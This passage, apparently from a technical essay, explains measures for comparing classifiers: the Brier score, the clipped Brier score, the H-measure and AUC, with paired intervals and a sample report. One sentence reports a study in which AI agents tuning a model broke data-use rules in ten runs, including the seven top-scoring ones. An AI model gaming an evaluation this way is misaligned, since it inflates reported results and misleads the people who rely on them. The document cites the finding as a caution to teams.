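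Net benefit and the average loss $L$ rank two models the same way at a given threshold, because $\text{NB}(c) = p - L/(1-c)$. The user draws the decision curve by plotting net benefit over the plausible thresholds, and can add curves for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. If one model's curve is highest across the range, the user can simply choose that model.

Curves that cross are harder to compare because net benefit doesn't average well across patients. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. The unit of net benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment after subtracting its burden. This gain is smaller for patients who mind the side effects more, so an average over patients combines units of different sizes. Averaging the loss $L$ avoids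 this problem because $L$ keeps the harm of an untreated cancer fixed and varies only the burden of treatment.

### Equal weights on every cost: the Brier score

To average the loss over costs, take one positive with a score of $q$. A user who sets the threshold at $c$ misses it whenever $c$ is above $q$, at a cost of $1-c$. A negative with the same score costs $c$ whenever $c$ is below $q$. If every cost proportion between 0 and 1 counts equally, the average costs are

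$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}, \qquad \int_0^q c\,dc = \frac{q^2}{2}$$

which are half the squared errors of the forecast. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss of someone who takes the scores at face value and has no idea of the costs. Miscalibration raises the score because it leads such a person to the wrong threshold.

Other weights $w(c)$ inside the integrals give other measures. Hand and Anagnostopoulos cite a result, used by Buja and colleagues in 2005, that every differentiable proper scoring rule has this form. Choosing such a rule therefore means choosing weights on costs.

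With $w(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, the two integrals become $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$, which is log loss. This spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of $c$, so cost proportions from 0.001 to 0.01 get slightly more weight than those from 0.1 to 0.5. Under the Brier score they get less than a fortieth as much. Log loss suits users for whom one kind of error may be hundreds of times worse, but it is sensitive to a few overconfident forecasts. A positive with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, one with a score of 0.0001 adds 9.2, and one with a score of 0 makes log loss infinite. The corresponding squared errors are 0.98, 0.9998 and 1.

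The Brier score's weakness is that it includes cost proportions no user would have. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers made this objection in 2017, using simulated medical tests for a disease that 20 percent of patients have. Flores and colleagues reran the simulation with a million patients and added their own measure, which averages only over cost proportions from 5 to 20 percent. The table gives some of the results.

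| Test | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Brier score, 5–20% only (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
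| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The highly specific test has the best Brier score here, but a doctor who treats at a 5 percent risk would do better by treating everyone than by using it. AUC doesn't distinguish the highly specific test from the highly sensitive one, since both score 0.73.

### Equal weights on a plausible range: the clipped Brier score

The last column of the table is the clipped Brier score. The user chooses the lowest and highest plausible cost proportions, $a$ and $b$, and gives equal weight to every value between them. The calculation has three steps.

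1. Move every score below $a$ up to $a$ and every score above $b$ down to $b$, and compute the Brier score.
2. Do the same to a perfect forecast, which gives every positive 1 and every negative 0, and subtract its Brier score.
3. Divide by $b-a$.

The result is twice the average loss over the range. (Flores and colleagues print the formula without the factor of two, but it is in their proof and doesn't affect the order of models.)

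Suppose the lender estimates that its cost proportion is between 0.6 and 0.8 and uses the recalibrated probabilities for the ten applicants. The full Brier score is 0.125 for model A and 0.133 for model B, so A is slightly better. The clipped score, which covers only the lender's range, is 0.195 for A and 0.120 for B, so B is better by a wider margin. The order reverses because A's advantage comes from cost proportions below 0.5, which this lender has ruled out. Both scores are too optimistic for both models because the probabilities were fitted to the same ten outcomes.

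In the tamoxifen comparison, the model with the lowest loss between thresholds of 1.66 and 3 percent also had the worst full Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three. Flores and colleagues had trained it with an internal threshold of 2 percent, which improved it in that range but worsened its forecasts elsewhere.

Clipping removes any reason to be accurate outside the range. If $a$ is 5 percent, forecasts of 1 and 4 percent get the same loss, which is harmless as long as nobody uses the forecasts for another purpose. The range also has to be right, so Flores and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each cost proportion to see whether a small change in the bounds would alter the choice. The forecasts must be probabilities, so a raw credit score would need recalibration first.

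### The H-measure

Hand's alternative to AUC, the H-measure, averages the minimum loss with the same cost weights $w(c)$ for every model, and the weights can favour some cost proportions without ruling any out. To put this average, $L$, on a familiar scale, Hand divides it by the loss of a score that can't tell the classes apart. The best use of such a score is to flag everyone when $c$ is below the base rate and nobody when it is above, so its average loss is

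$$L_{\max} = (1-p)\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc + p\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

H is 1 for a score that separates the classes perfectly and 0 for one that is useless. An H of 0.4 means that the model's loss is 40 percent lower than a useless score's. With equal weights on every $c$, H is the Brier skill score of the recalibrated probabilities.

#### The default weights

Hand wanted researchers to choose $w$ from what they know about the problem. He also wanted a default, so that two researchers with the same data would get the same figure. He rejected equal weights because they give a cost proportion of one in a billion as much weight as one of a half. His default in 2009 was the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density $6c(1-c)$, which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. For a user who thinks false positives are worse, he suggested Beta(4,2), which peaks at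 0.75.

That is the cost proportion of a lender who loses \$3,000 on a default and \$1,000 on turning away an applicant who would have repaid. The two models rank in opposite orders under the default weights and the lender's own weights.

| Weights on cost proportions | H for model A | H for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.515 | 0.479 |
| Beta(4,2) | 0.440 | 0.556 |

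Beta(2,2) fits rare events badly, since it puts less than 1 percent of its weight on cost proportions below 0.05. Researchers with base rates of 0.024 and 0.00032 looked for another standard, according to *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*. The paper's example is card fraud, where a false alarm may cost a phone call and a missed fraud thousands of dollars. Its new default is Beta(1+p, 2−p), whose peak is at the base rate $p$. (The paper describes this as equal to Beta(2,2) for balanced classes, but the formula gives the slightly flatter Beta(1.5, 1.5).)

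The new default moves the peak to the right place but leaves most of the weight far from it. With one fraud per 1,000 legitimate payments, the peak is where a missed fraud costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. But the density is close to $2(1-c)$, so half of the weight falls on cost proportions above 0.29, where a missed fraud costs less than two and a half times as much. The paper also has a more flexible version for a user with a best guess $\tilde c$:

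$$\alpha = (k-2)\,\tilde c + 1, \qquad \beta = (k-2)(1-\tilde c) + 1$$

The weights are Beta(α, β), and a higher $k$ concentrates them around $\tilde c$. In the fraud example, raising $k$ from the default of 3 to 100 lowers the average cost proportion from about a third to about 0.011. A guess of $\tilde c = 0.75$ with $k=6$ gives the lender's Beta(4,2).

#### The bank data

Hand used data on a small set of bank customers to show that AUC and H can disagree on real data. He fitted two logistic regressions to predict whether customers would turn out good or bad. One used age, number of children, number of other dependants and whether the customer had a phone. The other used the value of the customer's home, the mortgage balance and several kinds of monthly outgoings.

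| | AUC | H |
|---|---|---|
| Age, family and phone | 0.567 | 0.038 |
| Home and outgoings | 0.591 | 0.035 |

The model with the higher AUC has the lower H, so the two measures can order real models differently. But the gaps are only 0.024 in AUC and 0.003 in H, and Hand gives no margins of error. Each model removes less than 4 percent of the loss of a useless score, so a bank would have little reason to use either, and the example doesn't show that the difference would have mattered to this bank. AUC and H disagree more on Hand's artificial curves. One with an AUC of 0.5 has an H of 0.348, while two with an AUC of 0.75 have H values of 0.293 and 0.286. Much of that contrast comes from the dent in the first curve, which H ignores because Hand computes H from the curve's convex hull.

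#### Is the default arbitrary?

Hand admits that the default weights in his H measure are arbitrary. He argues that any average over unknown costs involves an arbitrary choice, and that using the same weights for every model is "far less worrying" than using AUC's weights, which differ between models. He recommends reporting H under both the researcher's own weights and the default.

The reply defends the H-measure against AUC for users who set thresholds by cost, but it doesn't make the default informative about any particular decision, as the lender's reversal shows. Flores and colleagues also make the practical objection that few experts can say how spread out a beta distribution should be, though many can name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds. The clipped Brier score is easier to justify for those experts. The H-measure suits someone who has a best guess and doesn't want to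 exclude any threshold.

H also depends on the base rate, because the loss does, so comparing H between populations with different base rates can mislead. Hand and Anagnostopoulos suggest averaging over plausible base rates when the future one is unknown. Hand's 2009 calculation uses the best threshold for each cost, so miscalibration doesn't affect H. The later notes estimate the loss by setting the threshold at $c$ without recalibrating the scores, so miscalibration does affect the result.

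### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it weights equally | What the user must know | Does calibration count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Every share flagged | Nothing | No |
| Precision or recall at k | Nothing; all the weight is on one rank | The quota | No |
| Partial AUC | Every false positive rate in a range | The range | No |
| Weighted AUC | Nothing; the user sets a density over false positive rates | The density | No |
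| Policy Youden index | The two classes, whatever their sizes | The chance of acting on each score | Only if the policy uses probabilities |
| AUPRC | Every positive, by the precision at its score | The base rate in use | No |
| Net benefit | Nothing; all the weight is on one cost proportion | The cost proportion | Yes |
| Brier score | Every cost proportion from 0 to 1 | Nothing | Yes |
| Log loss | Every log odds of the cost proportion | Nothing | Yes |
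| Clipped Brier score | Every cost proportion in a range | The range | Yes, where it affects decisions in the range |
| H-measure | Nothing; beta weights, the same for every model | The weights, or a default, and the base rate | Not in the 2009 version |

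## Comparing two models and reporting the result

Different measures can favour different models on the same test data. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results can often find one that supports the model it already preferred, so it is better to pick the measure first.

1. Write down the plausible range of thresholds, shares flagged or cost proportions, and choose a measure that weights that range.
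2. Score both models on the same cases, using none that helped to train either model or choose its settings.
3. Plot both ROC curves on one graph and mark the range. Use a logarithmic horizontal axis if the range lies at low false positive rates.
4. Note whether the curves cross, and where.
5. Compute the chosen measure for each model, with a paired 95 percent interval for the difference.
6. Report AUC beside it, with a sentence on what it weights.

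If the curves cross outside the range of thresholds the user might choose, one model is still better throughout that range. If they cross inside it, as the curves for models A and B do for a lender who will make between three and six loans, which model scores higher depends on how the measure weights the thresholds.

Such a lender can also keep both models, as Provost and Fawcett suggest in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They combine classifiers along the convex hull of all the ROC curves and switch between them as costs or capacity change. If the measured curves are accurate, the combination is at least as good as its best member at every threshold, but the lender has to maintain several models.

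### How often ROC curves cross

Hand argues that the curves of two models are likely to cross, because developers usually improve a model in small steps and compare each version with the last. The curves are therefore close together, and one is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998), which compared several kinds of classifier on ten public data sets. A single classifier was best throughout on only one data set. Provost and Fawcett add that very few of the 100 separate runs behind those averages had a classifier that was best throughout, and that Bradley's 1997 study of six learning methods on six medical data sets found no such classifier.

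These counts overstate how often the curves of two particular models cross. When several classifiers are compared, there is no overall winner if any rival beats the leader at any point on the curve. Sampling noise can also make measured curves cross when the true ones don't. Confidence bands around the whole curve, which Macskassy and Provost introduced to machine learning from medical statistics, help a reader judge whether a crossing could be noise.

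In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI agents improve a model that predicts late flights, then scored the resulting models on a million flights. For two of these models, they estimated how many positives each would find for a team that sees a million cases a month, 10,000 of them positive.

| Cases reviewed each month | Positives found, AUC 0.770 | Positives found, AUC 0.747 |
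|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 |

The AUC gap is more than thirty times its standard error (the typical size of the error from testing on a sample), but the model with the lower AUC is better for a team that can review only 5,000 cases. Statistical significance doesn't show that a difference in AUC matters at the user's threshold.

*Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two heart-rhythm indices with the same AUC of 0.74, one better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. In *Accurate classification of carotid endarterectomy indication*, a study of operations on a neck artery, a model with an AUC of 0.918 on the training data had limited recall at false positive rates below 2 percent.

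But the model with the highest AUC is often the right choice. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon lander. For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the highest AUC also had the lowest false positive rate at 95 percent recall. Four of those eight faults were easy enough for the best detector to be almost perfect. Among the five harder faults, the two metrics agreed on the best detector for four.

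A model with a good curve can still fail because its threshold is badly set. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. One detector had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12 percent of the generated images at the default threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all images below that. This problem is separate from crossing curves, and a lower threshold might fix it, but it is a reason to report results at the threshold the user will set.

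### Choosing settings by cross-validated AUC

Most comparisons take place before the final test, when developers choose a model's settings. In cross-validation, they split the training data into parts, fit the model on all but one part, score it on the part left out, often by AUC, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They then keep the settings with the best average score.

An example from Provost and Fawcett, slightly altered, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are positive. One setting puts 20 positives at the top of the list and orders the rest at random, for an AUC of 0.70. Another puts 22 negatives at the bottom and orders the rest at random, for an AUC of 0.72. Cross-validation on AUC keeps the second setting. A user who reviews the top 20 cases would then find about 13 positives, but would have found 20 with the discarded setting. The final test won't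 reveal this loss because it doesn't include the discarded setting.

Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, found that versions of AUC that emphasise low false positive rates match practitioners' needs better than AUC does. They also found that no measure based on labelled anomalies is informative if the anomalies in the validation data differ from those that appear later.

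*U-Trustworthy Models.Reliability, Competence, and Confidence in Decision-Making* (2024) reports an experiment that favours AUC. The experiment tuned a classifier that predicts home ownership from the most similar known cases, or neighbours. Tuning by AUC selected 200 neighbours, and tuning by accuracy selected 150. With each model at its best threshold, the one with 200 neighbours gave the higher utility. The experiment used one data set and shows only that AUC can be a better tuning criterion than accuracy. Someone who can write down the utility can tune for it directly.

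### How precisely a test set measures AUC

The strongest practical case for AUC is that it uses every case in the test set, so chance affects it less than it affects a measure of the top of the list. Hanley and McNeil's formula for its standard error, with $A$ for the AUC, $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

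$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and $Q_2$ the chance that a random positive outscores two random negatives.

For an AUC of 0.856 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, $Q_1$ is 0.748, $Q_2$ is 0.790 and $A^2$ is 0.733. The three terms in the numerator are 0.12, 1.54 and 56.79, and sum to 58.45. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.024, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.90. The formula is approximate because the true error depends on the shapes of the score distributions. For the two bell-curve detectors that share this AUC, the exact standard errors are 0.019 and 0.026.

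The standard error of a recall $r$ measured on the same 100 positives is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/100}$. At a recall of 50 percent this is 0.05, about twice the standard error of the AUC, and the 95 percent interval runs from 40 to 60 percent. The threshold adds uncertainty because, with 1,000 negatives, the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 percent depends on the ten or so highest-scoring negatives. For detector 1, whose true recall at that rate is 20 percent, this raises the standard error from 0.040 to 0.052.

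Beam compared how small an improvement in a model AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) could each detect. In simulations with 10,000 cases, AUPRC was typically about 10 percent less precise than AUC, and about 30 percent less precise for a weak model at a base rate of 1 percent. AUPRC was more precise only for excellent models when at most a fifth of the cases were positive. On nearly 70,000 records of diabetes patients, AUC could detect differences about 40 percent smaller than AUPRC could. Beam concludes that a developer who cares about AUPRC should often use AUC to choose a model and then report that model's AUPRC.

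That advice depends on how models improve. Beam represents improvement by adding the same amount to every positive's score, which raises the whole ROC curve, so the curves he compares never cross. AUC is the more sensitive guide if real models improve this way, but otherwise its precision may not help. For example, detectors 1 and 2 have the same AUC, so no amount of data would separate them by that measure. Yet their recalls at a false positive rate of 1 percent differ by about four standard errors, even in a test with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives.

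*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* uses a two-stage procedure to choose between comparing full and partial AUCs. The first stage tests whether the curves depart from a standard shape, under which the model with the higher AUC also has the higher partial AUC. If the test finds no departure, the second stage compares the full AUCs for greater statistical power. Otherwise, it compares the partial AUCs. But the test may miss a departure in a small sample, where the extra power is most tempting.

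### Paired intervals and what they leave out

When both models score the same cases, an unusually hard batch of positives lowers both AUCs, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. If two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.024, their difference has a standard error of 0.034 when they come from separate samples, but 0.015 when they come from the same sample and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. As *pROC* notes, a small difference can therefore be significant when the curves are strongly correlated, while a larger one may not be in a small sample.

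A bootstrap gives a paired interval for almost any measure. The analyst draws a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, and computes the difference between the two models' scores on it. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. The DeLong test makes the same paired comparison without resampling, but only for AUC. He and colleagues list omitting this test as a common error, and cite a study that ranked models with AUCs of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.95 on those figures alone.

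A bootstrap should resample related observations together. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) uses several image slices from each medical case, and its bootstrap draws whole cases. Treating each slice as independent would have made the interval too narrow. The paper sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 1 percent on separate calibration data.

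An interval of this kind describes two finished models on cases like those in the test. It doesn't show that one way of building models is better than another, because training the same way twice can give different results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six combinations of agent and language model 52 times. AUCs from repeated runs of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.011, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average AUCs.

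The interval also doesn't account for change over time or mistakes in handling the data. The agents' models beat the starting code by an average of 0.028 in AUC on flights from 2006, the year of the data used to tune them, but by only 0.009 on flights from 2007. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. A team should therefore check for such violations before ranking models, and confirm its choice on later data.

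### When data are few

A detector that raises no false alarms on a small test may still raise many in use. If its actual false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ negatives is $(1-f)^n$, or roughly $e^{-nf}$. This chance falls to 5 percent when $nf$ is about 3, so if the test produces no false alarms, we can rule out a rate above $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, we need about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

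Adding negatives barely reduces the uncertainty in an AUC estimate once they far outnumber the positives. In the worked example, raising their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.0242 to 0.0239. Extra negatives help much more when estimating performance at a threshold near the top of the list, and they usually take little work to add when positives are rare. Reviewers need to read only the extra cases that score above the threshold, since the others can't be false alarms.

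A team that can't get more data can widen the range of thresholds, for example by replacing recall at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent with partial AUC up to 1 percent. Partial AUC is steadier because it uses more cases, but it gives weight to thresholds the team won't use. The range should stop well short of any point where the two models' ROC curves cross.

The team can also use AUC as a first filter. If a model's ROC curve has no dents and its AUC is 0.60, its recall can be at most 21 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent, so the team can drop it if another model clearly does better. To choose between models with similar AUCs, the team must also assume that their curves don't cross at the false positive rates it will use, and the report should state that assumption.

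### A sample report

The paragraph below reports a comparison for the company that screens messages. The results are invented but close to what detectors 1 and 2 would produce.

> We receive about a million messages a day and can review 2,000, which limits the false positive rate to roughly 0.1 percent. Before the test, we therefore chose recall at that rate as our measure. We set each detector's threshold on September's messages and compared the detectors on 500 harmful and 20,000 harmless messages from October, none of which we had used for training or tuning. Detector 2 caught 180 of the harmful messages (36 percent) and detector 1 caught 28 (6 percent). The difference is 30 percentage points, with a paired 95 percent interval of 26 to 35 from 2,000 bootstrap samples that kept each sender's messages together. Each detector flagged 20 harmless messages, which implies about 1,000 false alarms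 a day (plausibly 600 to 1,500). The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 27 percent, far above any rate we could use. AUC was 0.861 for detector 1 and 0.853 for detector 2 (difference 0.008, interval −0.020 to 0.036). We did not use AUC to choose because it gives equal weight to every share of messages we might flag, from none to all. We recommend detector 2, and will measure its recall and false alarms again on November's messages before we put it into service.
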